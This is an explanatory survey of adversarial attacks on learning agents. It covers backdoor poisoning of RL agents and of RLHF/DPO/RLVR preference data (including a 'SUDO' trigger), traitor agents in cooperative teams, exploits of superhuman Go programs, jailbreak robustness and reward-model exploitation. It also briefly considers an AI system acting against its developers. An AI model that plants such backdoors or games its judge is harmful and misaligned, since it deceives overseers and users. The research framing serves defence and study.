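In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents learning to play Atari games. The attacker adds a pattern to a few of the agent's observations during training. On those observations, the agent receives a reward of 1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. The agent learns the game from the remaining observations as usual, so its normal play looks almost the same as an unpoisoned agent's.

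Poisoning as little as 0.025% of the training data, or 250 observations in a million, was enough to corrupt an agent. If the pattern in the poisoned observations appears nowhere else, the network has no other data about it that could contradict them.

An attack that gives a fixed reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for other actions can fail when the agent also takes future rewards into account. Suppose an attacker wants a driving agent to swerve when the trigger appears. Swerving earns 1 but ends in a crash, with no further reward. Braking earns −1 but leads to later rewards worth 10, so the agent learns to brake. Fixed rewards can also damage normal behaviour, because an agent may take a longer route to collect more of the attacker's rewards.

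Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, solve both problems by waiting until the episode is over. The attacker then knows how much reward followed the triggered step and can subtract it:

poisoned reward = (c for the chosen action, −c for any other) − α · γ · V

V is the total reward that followed, γ is the discount factor, and c and α control the strength of the attack. In the driving example, with c and α both 1, swerving is worth 1 and braking −1, whatever happens afterwards. The attacker also adjusts the reward at the previous step so that the poisoned step doesn't affect how the agent values the actions leading up to it. If the attacker knows the values exactly, the best policy under the altered rewards always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears and otherwise behaves like the best policy for the original task.

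The table compares SleeperNets with a version of TrojDRL that can't change the agent's actions during training. "Obeys" is the average probability that the poisoned agent takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present. "Normal score" is the poisoned agent's score without the trigger, as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's score, capped at 100%.

| Task | SleeperNets: obeys | SleeperNets: normal score | TrojDRL: obeys | TrojDRL: normal score |
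|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging on a highway | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |
| Robot car navigation | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Car racing | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Breakout (Atari) | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |

These are averages over three training runs, and the normal scores varied a lot. In robot car navigation, the standard deviation was about 25 percentage points, so a developer would have trouble noticing a loss of 3.5%.

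SleeperNets needed to poison 0.25% of observations on the highway task to succeed more than 95% of the time. Rathbun and colleagues reduced the share to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading by poisoning only when the attack's success rate was below 100%.

The attacker must have broken into the computer where the agent trains, and someone with that much access could simply sabotage the training run. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker who wants the developer to test the agent, find nothing wrong and deploy it.

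### Triggers and access in practice

Jiang and colleagues object that attackers rarely have the access to the training environment that poisoning usually requires. Several newer attacks need less access because they exploit things developers get from other people.

Developers often train agents in simulators they didn't write or on rented computers. The 2026 paper *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes an attack called Daze, in which a malicious simulator developer plants a backdoor by subtly changing how the simulated world works. The paper reports that Daze matches or outperforms traditional backdoor attacks, even though the attacker neither sees nor alters the agent's rewards.

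The attacker must also be able to show the agent the trigger after deployment. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) considers robots that combine several kinds of input, only some of which an attacker can control. For example, a printed pattern can change the camera image but not the robot's other inputs. The paper's method designs printable triggers for this situation and outperformed earlier backdoor attacks on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

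In a two-player game, the trigger can be a sequence of legal moves by the opponent. *BACKDOORL* (2021) planted such a trigger by training the victim to imitate two kinds of demonstrations. In one kind, an expert plays an ordinary opponent. In the other, a player that loses quickly faces an opponent making the trigger moves. The victim therefore plays well until it sees the trigger. An opponent who uses the trigger resembles an adversarial policy, except that the attacker created the weakness instead of searching for it.

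BACKDOORL requires full control over the victim's training. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) requires much less control, because the attacker only supplies agents or parts of the environment that the victim interacts with during training. Afterwards, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it. The paper trains a separate network to decide when to use the trigger, and penalizes it for every step spent on trigger moves because frequent use might reveal the trigger.

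Some attacks don't involve the training data. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes one, InfrectroRL, which inserts a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished network. Checking the training data wouldn't reveal the backdoor, so a developer who downloads a trained policy also has to trust whoever distributes it.

### Recorded data and human preferences

Agents that learn entirely from recorded data, known as offline learners, are especially vulnerable. The attacker can study the whole data set before choosing what to change, and the agent can't check the records by trying actions itself. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on coverage, which is how well the data represent the sequences of states and actions that matter to the policy. An attack of this kind may not need to teach the agent anything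 false.

Language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback have a similar weakness. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who corrupts the choices therefore corrupts the reward used to train the language model.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) describes this as an optimization problem like the one for rewards. The attacker looks for the fewest extra comparisons that will bring the trained policy within a chosen distance of the target.

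Experiments suggest that a small share of the data is enough:

- *GREAT* (2025) reports that earlier attacks succeeded with as little as 1% to 5% poisoned data. In one of them, by Rando and Tramèr, adding the word "SUDO" to a prompt made the model give harmful answers.
- According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues planted backdoors with 0.5% poisoned data in models trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.
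- SAFER also cites an attack by Wu and colleagues that manipulated models by reversing only 0.3% of the preference labels.

These figures come from different models and attacks with different goals, so they don't show which training method is safest. But 0.5% of 100,000 comparisons is only 500, which one paid annotator could plausibly supply. As in TrojDRL, such a small share can be enough because the attacker supplies nearly all the training examples that contain the trigger if ordinary prompts don't contain it.

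*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, a less obviously harmful backdoor that makes a model write unusually long answers when a prompt starts with a trigger word. Reviewers could easily miss it because each answer might look reasonable by itself.

Training can be corrupted even when a program replaces human judges. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example by running code. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a small amount of poisoned training data could plant a trigger that made a model ignore its safety training.

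Attackers need the least access when a system keeps learning from the public. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release in 2016.

### Limits on the damage

A developer can sometimes prove that small reward changes won't matter. For an agent that keeps a table of estimated action values, Zhang and colleagues show that poisoning can't permanently change the policy if every alteration is smaller than

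(1 − γ) · gap / 2

The gap is the smallest difference in long-term value between the best and second-best actions in any state. For a single choice between options worth 1.0 and 0.6, the limit is 0.2, since lowering the first and raising the second by 0.2 would make them equal. If the agent keeps making choices and γ = 0.9, the same gap of 0.4 gives a limit of 0.02, because the attacker can alter future rewards too.

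In the row of five squares, the limit was 0.0069, while attacks succeeded with changes of 0.1. The guarantee also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and it covers only what the agent eventually learns. Designing a task with larger gaps between good and bad actions would raise the limit, but multiplying all the rewards by ten wouldn't help if the attacker could also make changes ten times as large.

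Robust estimation protects against an attacker who makes large changes to a few records. In the earlier example, changing one of the second option's ten records from 0.6 to 5.6 raises the average to 1.1 but leaves the median at 0.6. The attacker would have to alter about half the records to move the median. For a rare action, however, half may be only a handful, and in a task with images, the agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so each state may have only one record. The median is also a poor substitute for the average when rewards are naturally uneven, as in a gamble that usually pays nothing.

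A developer who trains on recorded data can divide the records into separate parts, train a policy on each, and let the policies vote on each action. Suppose 40 of 50 policies choose one action and 10 choose another. If each poisoned record can affect only one part, it changes at most one vote, so 14 poisoned records can't change the decision. But each policy has less data to learn from, the guarantee covers one decision at a time, and an attacker who controls 500 records could affect every part.

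Some developers use filters to find unreliable comparisons in preference data. SAFER examines the reward model's internal features to find the annotations that influence it most. These methods depend on poisoned comparisons looking different from honest ones, but people often disagree about which answer is better. Filters that look for a fixed trigger phrase can also miss backdoors like those studied in GREAT, which also respond to triggers absent from the poisoned data.

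Backdoors are hard to remove after training. Kiourti and colleagues found that existing defences for image classifiers didn't work on their agents, and fine-tuning weakened the backdoors in BACKDOORL but didn't fully remove them. Plan2Cleanse uses Monte Carlo planning to defend an agent that has already been trained. When the trigger is a series of moves, a defender has to recognize a pattern spread over many steps, any one of which may look harmless.

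Rathbun and colleagues recommend training on isolated systems that attackers can't easily reach and monitoring for signs of an attack. Their method can require very large reward changes, which a developer might detect by checking for outliers. Isolation and monitoring wouldn't help much against a simulator that was already malicious when the developer installed it, particularly if, like Daze, it doesn't change the rewards.

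## What can one hostile member do to a team of cooperating agents?

An attacker who can't interfere with training may still be able to take over one member of a trained team, such as a drone in a search party. The rest of the team has learned to rely on that member.

### Why cooperative training leaves teams fragile

Agents that train as a team usually share one reward, so none gains by harming another, and none encounters a hostile teammate during training. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that self-play exposes weaknesses in zero-sum games, where each agent gains from its opponent's mistakes, but not in cooperative games. Exposing a partner's weakness in a cooperative game reduces both agents' reward, so they learn to avoid the situations where it matters, and the weakness remains.

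Agents that train together also settle on conventions that other partners may not share. In one layout of Overcooked, a video game about two cooks in a kitchen, one cook has to pass onions to the other. Lauffer and colleagues trained two sets of self-play agents, encouraging random actions more strongly in one set than in the other. Agents from the same set often worked well together, but agents from different sets were completely incompatible.

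Some training algorithms rely on every agent cooperating. QMIX, a standard method, estimates the team's total reward by combining each agent's estimate of the value of its own best action. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) explains that the team estimate becomes unreliable when an agent chooses any other action.

### Taking over one soldier

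Lin and colleagues (not the group that timed attacks on Atari agents) attacked a QMIX team of five soldiers fighting five enemies in StarCraft II. The attacker froze the policies of four soldiers and used ordinary reinforcement learning to find the fifth soldier's most harmful actions. The table shows the results of 500 games in which the attacker controlled that soldier directly.

| How the attacker chose the soldier's actions | Team's average reward | Games won |
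|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.0 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.1 | 3.4% |
| The action the soldier itself rated worst | 10.5 | 1.0% |
| With a trained policy | 9.4 | 0% |

The attacker could do almost as much damage by falsifying what the soldier observed, but calculating the changes requires the soldier's weights. The observation has 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes added up to 8.3 on average, about as much as moving four numbers from one end of the range to the other. He and colleagues later tested a transformer-based attack on a similar team, and it lowered the team's reward and win rate more than several earlier attacks did.

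The team's win rate fell from 99.8% to 3.4% when one soldier acted randomly, and to 0% when that soldier was trained to make the team lose. This doesn't prove that one traitor can corrupt a team, because losing one useful soldier may be enough to lose an even fight. The trained soldier mostly ran away and hid until its team was nearly dead, then approached the enemy and got killed. Lin and colleagues occasionally saw it lure teammates away too. A comparison with a team of four would show how much harm the traitor did beyond being absent.

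*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes similar behaviour: the traitor first flees, then influences the others. Attacks on one member's actions succeeded against both QMIX and MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, although the QMIX team still won some games on one map.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives better evidence that teammates can be misled. Its adversaries were neutral bystanders with no job on the team, so they could not have made StarCraft teams lose by neglecting one. Their actions must have caused the losses, either by misleading the victims or by getting in their way.

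### Leading teammates into bad positions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, trained an adversary specifically to change what its teammates do. It can't alter their observations or read their weights. It has access to the full game state during training, but afterwards it acts only on its own observations.

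One obvious way to measure influence is mutual information, which is how much knowing the adversary's action a reduces uncertainty about a teammate's next action b:

mutual information = H(b) − H(b | a)

H measures uncertainty, given the current situation and the teammates' present actions. An adversary rewarded for this quantity can earn reward without influencing its teammates by making the second term small. If it advances whenever they are about to advance, its action predicts theirs perfectly without changing what they do. Copying teammates is also easier to learn than influencing them, because their policies are fixed and only the adversary is learning.

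Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term. They also replace the first with something more useful to an attacker, since unpredictable teammates aren't necessarily losing ones. A second learning agent, the oracle, picks a harmful target action for each teammate at every step, and the adversary receives

reward = harm to the team + λ · (how close the teammates' predicted actions are to their targets)

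A separate network makes the predictions, and the constant λ weights the second part. The oracle learns by trial and error which targets lead to the worst results for the whole team. It sets definite targets for teammates that are easy to influence and vaguer ones for the rest.

In a StarCraft battle of ten soldiers against eleven, the adversary split its own side into two groups. The first group met the entire enemy force while the second was still on its way. The soldiers also spread their shots over many enemies instead of killing them one at a time, so more enemies kept firing back for longer.

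This attack outperformed competing attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Li and colleagues report the adversary's reward rather than the team's win rate, so the results can't be compared with the fall from 99.8% to 0%. Both changes to the reward mattered. In a task where separate agents control the joints of one running robot, restoring the second term of the mutual information made the attack weaker than Gleave and colleagues' original method.

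The researchers also ran the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. The adversary's reward was the distance between the robots, so it could score by driving away. It did so under the rival attacks, and the other robots gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one robot left the group and joined the adversary. The effect was modest, since only one of the nine other robots was misled, but the adversary couldn't have caused it just by staying away.

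### Attacks through messages

Some teams exchange messages, usually lists of numbers whose meaning the agents worked out during training. A hostile member can use these messages to influence teammates that can't see it. Li and colleagues describe how an attacker can either alter the internal representations that agents send each other or learn its own harmful messages from scratch.

A message goes straight into the receiver's network, so sending a harmful one resembles an attack on observations, except that the attacker uses a channel the team deliberately provided. An altered camera image has to stay close to the real scene, but that limit may not apply to a message, which only has to be one the receiver will accept. Even meaningless messages can do harm, as Czempin and Gleave found in Simple Push.

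An agent can limit the damage from a hostile teammate by deciding many times, each time from a small subset of the messages it receives, and then taking the most common decision. Suppose it has nine teammates, one of them hostile, and makes a decision from every pair of messages. The hostile teammate's message is in 8 of the 36 pairs, so it can't change the result if the other 28 all lead to the same action. But each decision uses only two messages. If the agent needs reports from five teammates to locate a target, this method could make it play badly even when no teammate is hostile.

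### An adversary that has to be sensible

Refusing to work is such an effective attack that it can make testing and training useless. In a cooperative game like one that Lauffer and colleagues use, both players receive the score shown.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner that minimizes the score always plays E. The agent gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the partner also ruins its own score.

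Their remedy is to require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might follow:

minimize the victim's score, subject to the adversary's policy being a best response to some possible partner

E is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. If the agent always plays A, the adversary can still choose D, which would be a best response to a partner who plays B. The agent can learn from this, and if it plays A and B half the time each, it guarantees an average of 0.5 against any sensible partner. The rule changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because the most harmful adversary is already a best response to the victim.

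Checking this condition for a neural network would be difficult, so rational policy gradient builds it into training. The adversary learns only to score well with a partner called the manipulator. The manipulator is trained to play in a way that gives the adversary habits that clash with the victim's, using a calculation of how its own behaviour will change the adversary's next learning step. The adversary also practises a little with the victim, so that it doesn't fail merely because the partner is unfamiliar. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

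In a cramped Overcooked kitchen, a self-play policy that scores 240 with another self-play policy scored 4.6 with a rational adversary. The policy had learned that the two cooks walk around each other clockwise. The adversary walked anticlockwise, which works well with a partner who does the same, but here each cook ended up waiting for the other to move.

Another experiment used a game in which two agents collect coins and score when their colours match. Neither agent could see where the other was. The table gives the scores of three victims.

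| How the victim trained | Ordinary adversary | Rational adversary seeking a low score | Rational adversary seeking high regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary seeking high regret | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary adversary collects no coins, so every victim scores 0 and the test doesn't reveal any difference between them. The adversary in the last column looks for a way of playing that works well with another trained agent but not with the victim. It exposed a weakness in the self-play policy that the adversary in the middle column had missed.

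A rational adversary is useful for testing whether an agent can work with unfamiliar partners, but it is a less suitable model of a hijacked robot, which need not act rationally. Some of Lauffer's comparison agents blocked their partners by standing in front of the plate dispenser, and a real attacker could do the same. To judge a team's defence against such blocking, we need to know the best result the loyal members could have achieved.

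### Learning whom to trust

One defence is to train the team with a randomly chosen member acting as a traitor. The loyal agents then learn a policy that does well on average across the possible traitors, but the best response to a loyal teammate may be very different from the best response to a traitor.

Suppose a robot can carry crates alone for 4 points, or with a partner for 10. If the partner is a traitor and drops the crate, the robot loses 10. When 10% of partners are traitors, carrying together earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points, so the robot always does it, and a traitor can keep dropping crates. When 40% are traitors, the average falls to 2, so the robot works alone and misses out on 6 points every time the partner is loyal.

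The group behind adversarial minority influence proposed a way to avoid this compromise. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, let each agent update its belief about who is loyal during the game. ("Byzantine" is the computer scientist's term for a component that may fail in any way at all, without the others knowing which one it is.) An agent with history H looks for the policy π that achieves

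max Σ p(θ | H) · (value of π against the worst traitor of type θ), summed over all types θ

A type θ specifies which agent, if any, is the traitor. Training only against random traitors uses the same formula with fixed probabilities p(θ).

In the crate example, say that loyal partners arrive late 10% of the time and traitors 70%. One late arrival raises the probability that the partner is a traitor from 10% to 44%, and a second raises it to 84%. Carrying together is worthwhile only below 30%, so the robot starts working alone after the first late arrival. If the partner then arrives on time, the probability falls to 21% and they can cooperate again. The robot will sometimes suspect a loyal partner, but it loses only a little each time.

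Real agents don't have access to these percentages, so the researchers train a network to estimate them from games in which the traitor's identity is known. The traitor learns faster than the team, as in the two-speed defence by Liu and colleagues.

Li and colleagues tested this in three small environments. In the StarCraft test, four soldiers face three enemies, so if one soldier is a traitor, the other three are still in an even fight they can win. This avoids the problem with the earlier five-against-five battle. Some soldiers trained without a defense against traitors followed the traitor out of the battle and left one teammate facing three enemies. In a team trained with a possible traitor but without beliefs, two wounded soldiers mistook the traitor's advance for help and retreated, which left a weaker teammate to die.

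Under attack, the team with beliefs did about as well as one that was told who the traitor was, and scored close to the maximum possible. When everyone was loyal, it cooperated about as well as an undefended team, so the defence reduced normal performance much less than retraining did in the bystander experiments. Lauffer and colleagues also found a defence that did not lower scores in the cramped kitchen. Agents that trained in pairs with their method scored 240 both with their usual partner and with each other.

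The mathematical guarantee for beliefs is weaker than these results. It is only that a policy with beliefs about who the traitor is will eventually do at least as well against the worst traitor as a policy without them, because enough evidence reveals the traitor. A short battle may end before that evidence accumulates, and a traitor can behave loyally until betrayal would do the most harm.

The method also assumes that the same single agent is the traitor for the whole game. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why this assumption matters with an attack that hits one agent first and then the teammates who respond. Teams trained against attacks on single agents learn to send help, and they were vulnerable to this attack.

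More traitors don't always do more harm, though, if they want to profit from the team rather than destroy it. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained teams of six to resist free-riders and found that a lone free-rider gained the most, since larger groups had less cooperation to exploit. Training against a free-rider that kept learning protected teams better than training against a fixed one. Using a population of free-riders or a league made no clear difference, at least in five training runs at the two easier levels.

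### Teams of language models

All these teams consist of small networks that trained together on one task. Teams of language models mostly coordinate through text, and their members often haven't trained together, so they may be less likely to depend on a private convention like walking clockwise. False messages are probably a bigger danger for them. A compromised member can write a false report in the same form as an honest one, and a paragraph has no obvious equivalent of a perturbation budget.

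The StarCraft win rates don't show how often such an attack would work, but the same two comparisons are needed to interpret it. One is how the team does without the compromised member, because a test might otherwise count the loss of that member's work as manipulation. The other is how the team does when the loyal members know which member is compromised, which shows how much of the damage they could have prevented.

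## What do exploits of superhuman game AIs show about other capable AI systems?

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as a hard target, reasoning that if even KataGo had serious weaknesses, many other AI systems probably would too. Together with the failed defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, their argument has three steps:

1. A Go program should be easier to make robust than a general AI system. It is far better than any human at its task, an attacker can only make legal moves, and resisting attacks is part of playing well.
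2. Go programs still aren't robust. Ordinary training left serious weaknesses in them, and none of the defences removed the ring attack.
3. We therefore shouldn't expect greater capability and simple defences to make other AI systems robust.

The Go results refute the idea that a system far better than people at a task will never make mistakes that an ordinary person wouldn't, because KataGo is a counterexample. But they don't show that language models or self-driving cars are as easy to exploit. That conclusion depends on an analogy between those systems and Go programs, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

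Some evidence for the first step comes from image recognition, where making a classifier more robust seems to make it less accurate. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) is an essay from FAR.AI, a non-profit whose researchers worked on both Go papers. It gives the example of DensePure, a defended image classifier that was 84% accurate on unaltered images when the best undefended one reached 91%. In Go, however, playing better and resisting attacks don't conflict in principle.

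In other ways, Go programs may be harder to protect from exploits than many other AI systems. A Go program has to move when its turn comes, and a single mistake can lose the whole game. Many other systems can decline a request, ask a person for help or reverse a bad decision.

### Objections to the comparison

KataGo's developer built it to play and analyse Go, not to withstand attackers. Tseng and colleagues tested whether adding defences would help, but the defended programs still lost to new adversaries. They tried only a few fairly simple defences, though, and they think a robust Go program may be possible with significant design changes. Cryptography gives some reason for hope. For decades people broke one code after another, but AES, a standard adopted in 2001, is still secure in practice, according to the FAR.AI essay.

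The attackers also practised against a frozen copy of KataGo for about a million games. No human player has faced an opponent who prepared this way. If someone could copy a Go champion and play the copy a million times, they might find a way to beat the champion too. The essay raises the possibility that people have similar blind spots, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive. Even so, an amateur can see the danger to a ring that KataGo misses.

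Anyone can download a model whose weights are public and attack it in private for as long as they like. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit or block suspicious users. An attacker might get around this by developing the attack on a similar public model. In Go, the trained adversary rarely beat Leela Zero, which it hadn't trained against, but Pelrine adapted the attack himself and won.

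The owner of a deployed system can also monitor and update it. KataGo's updates made existing adversaries much less effective, but retraining one to beat a newer network took little compute. Frequent updates might still make attacks too short-lived to be worth developing.

Monitoring requires some sign that an attack is under way. KataGo's confidence that it would win would not have helped, since it stayed high until shortly before the adversary captured its stones. A separate monitor might instead detect that one user keeps sending similar inputs. But if the system learns from the attacks it detects, attackers supply some of its training data and can try to poison that data.

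Finally, KataGo can't use advice given in words. A novice can learn to survive the ring attack from one sentence, and a language model could at least read that sentence. A general model that understands why a mistake is dangerous might also recognize new versions of it, which KataGo often failed to do even after training on many rings. None of the Go programs could use language, so the experiments can't show whether these abilities would make a model harder to exploit.

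### Does size make language models more robust?

The FAR.AI essay called for measurements of how robustness changes as models grow. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie, Tseng, Gleave and colleagues, 2024) reports such measurements for language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns).

In most of the tests, a model sorted texts into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. The main attack added ten tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, to the end of a text. It used the model's gradients to find replacements that would make it misclassify the text. The researchers counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes didn't make a model look less robust.

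Larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack almost always worked against the smallest model in one family, but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size didn't seem to matter when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

Training on attacked texts helped more. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute. They also resisted the attack better when the extra tokens came slightly before the end of the text, but no model resisted it reliably when the tokens came at the beginning. Moving the tokens would hardly matter to a person, but it defeated the defence, as small changes to rings did in Go.

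Howe and colleagues then compared the costs of attack and defence. Their results can be approximated by a simple relation for the compute an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate:

attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^k

If k is below 1, doubling the compute used for defensive training less than doubles the compute needed for an attack. With k = 0.5, for example, using a hundred times as much compute for defensive training means the attacker needs only ten times as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size the researchers studied, but it shrank as the models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

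These results support the Go argument that capability alone doesn't make a system robust, but they also give a reason to expect defences to work better on larger models. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which are small by current standards. In the one test where models had to refuse harmful requests, larger models were consistently more robust, which the researchers attribute to safety training.

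### Does more reasoning help?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it a chance to correct initial errors, much as search does for KataGo. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more compute for reasoning. This made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, without special training against those attacks. The attack's success rate fell towards zero in many cases, with important exceptions.

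Search had similarly mixed results in Go, where it easily stopped the pass attack but not the cyclic one.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for why extra reasoning doesn't always help language models resist attacks. It hypothesizes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, because the model can then understand the input well enough to apply its security instructions. Models that are already robust would therefore gain the most. Consistent with this, less robust models also benefited when the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes.

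If the hypothesis is right, a warning in words will help only when the model can recognize the situation described. KataGo's search is similarly limited because it depends on the network to suggest which moves to examine.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, as long as the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could see the reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the steps is only a partial defense, because some attacks extract them and others exploit models that use tools while reasoning.

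Other defences for language models have also failed against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections hide instructions in the text it reads.

The models in the reasoning experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

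### Forcing chess models to make illegal moves

The rules of chess determine whether a move is legal, whereas people can disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small networks of the type used in language models to predict the next move in a chess game. The networks received only the list of moves so far, so they had to infer the position and the rules.

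Let s be a legal sequence of moves after which the game can continue, W(s) the set of legal next moves, and m(s) the model's choice. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every such sequence s

An adversary looks for a counterexample by playing White against the model. On each turn, it picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. This requires access to the model's probabilities, but not skill at chess.

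In ordinary tests, the models trained on the largest data sets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. None of the 24 models was sound, and for most of them at least one adversary forced an illegal move in nearly every game. Models trained on 16 million games between people looked the most robust. The table shows how often one of these models made an illegal move.

| Start of the game | Against random legal moves | Against the adversary |
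|---|---|---|
| An opening from the training data | 11% | about 39% |
| 10 random moves by each player | 24% | 67% |
| 20 random moves by each player | 36% | 79% |
| 30 random moves by each player | 50% | 86% |

The model seems to have learned to continue familiar kinds of games without fully learning the rules. Training on more games reliably made the models more robust.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained a decoder to read the positions of the pieces from each network's internal activations. They then chose White's moves to make the decoder as inaccurate as possible. For one model, the decoded board still ruled out about 98% of the illegal moves the model made during this attack. The network contained the information it needed to avoid these mistakes but apparently didn't use it. A developer who finds a correct picture of the situation inside a model therefore can't assume that the model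 will act on it.

These networks have only 86 million parameters, and a few lines of ordinary code could block their illegal moves. The study provides little evidence about how robust much larger models are. But the networks learned from game records, not self-play, so the study does show that training without self-play can also combine excellent average results with a poor worst case.

### When one AI system judges another

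A training process can exploit an AI system even if nobody intends an attack. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the main model trains on scores from a second model, called the reward model. While the reward model stays fixed, the main model is in the same position as an adversary facing a frozen victim. It can earn as much reward from a scoring error as from a good answer.

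Suppose a judge scores almost every answer correctly, but one in every million answers is worthless and still gets the top score. A tester who checks a thousand random answers has a 0.1% chance of finding such a mistake. A system that generates a million random answers and keeps those with the top score has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Reinforcement learning may find one sooner, because it makes answers similar to those that scored well more likely.

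Similar failures already occur in other AI systems. According to the FAR.AI essay, reward models for language models can give high scores to gibberish. In another case, a system learned to fool human judges by appearing to grasp an object without grasping it. Developers of language models reduce the problem by penalising the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, much as regularised self-play does. The penalty discourages strange answers, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

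People can also correct the judge when they notice an exploit, so exploitation may only mean that training takes more human feedback. This is a good reply when people can recognize bad answers, but it is less convincing when the answers are too complex for people to check, which is also when developers would most need an AI judge.

The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high when the main system trains directly on the judge's score. It gives a low-to-medium rating to imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations and has less to gain from fooling a judge. Tests that developers use only to check a system get the same rating, but the system gets several chances to fool the test if developers keep adjusting the training until it passes. These ratings are subjective judgements.

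One remedy is to keep the main system from querying its tests and to use several independent tests, so that exploiting one doesn't defeat the whole check. Independence may be hard to achieve. Different groups built KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, yet all three misjudge rings of stones.

The Go results also show that greater ability may not protect a judge, since KataGo lost to a much smaller network that played terrible Go. But a Go adversary can train for as long as its owner likes, while the penalty and new human feedback both restrict a language model's search for the judge's mistakes. Exploitation of today's reward models has already been observed, but the claim that future systems will exploit judges in ways people can't detect is still a prediction.

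### Could people use a weakness to stop an AI system?

If a powerful AI system acted against its developers' wishes, a blind spot in the system might help them stop it, just as an amateur used one to beat superhuman Go programs. The developers would have copies of the system, access to its weights, and time to look for a weakness in advance.

They would also need the weakness to last. Adding a few ring positions to KataGo's training made the original cyclic adversary almost useless within months. A system that kept learning might lose its weaknesses in the same way, perhaps without anyone noticing.

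Making a system fail isn't always a safe way to stop it, either. When KataGo fails, it only loses a game, but a system that controls vehicles or a power station could do damage. Criminals could also exploit the same weakness.

People may be able to use a weakness in the main system to stop it, but a weakness in the judge may keep them from noticing that they need to. The FAR.AI essay treats the judge's weaknesses as the greater concern, since a system that shares people's aims can be exploitable without being dangerous. But if developers build both systems in the same way, they may not be able to remove the judge's weaknesses without also removing the main system's.

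### How to test the comparison

The FAR.AI essay suggests attacking strong programs in other games, such as Leela Chess Zero. Chess should be harder to exploit, because even search with handwritten rules can play it at a superhuman level, and Timbers and colleagues' attack on a chess program worked only early in the program's training. A reliable exploit against a superhuman chess program would show that the problem isn't limited to Go. If well-funded attacks kept failing, that would suggest Go is unusual.

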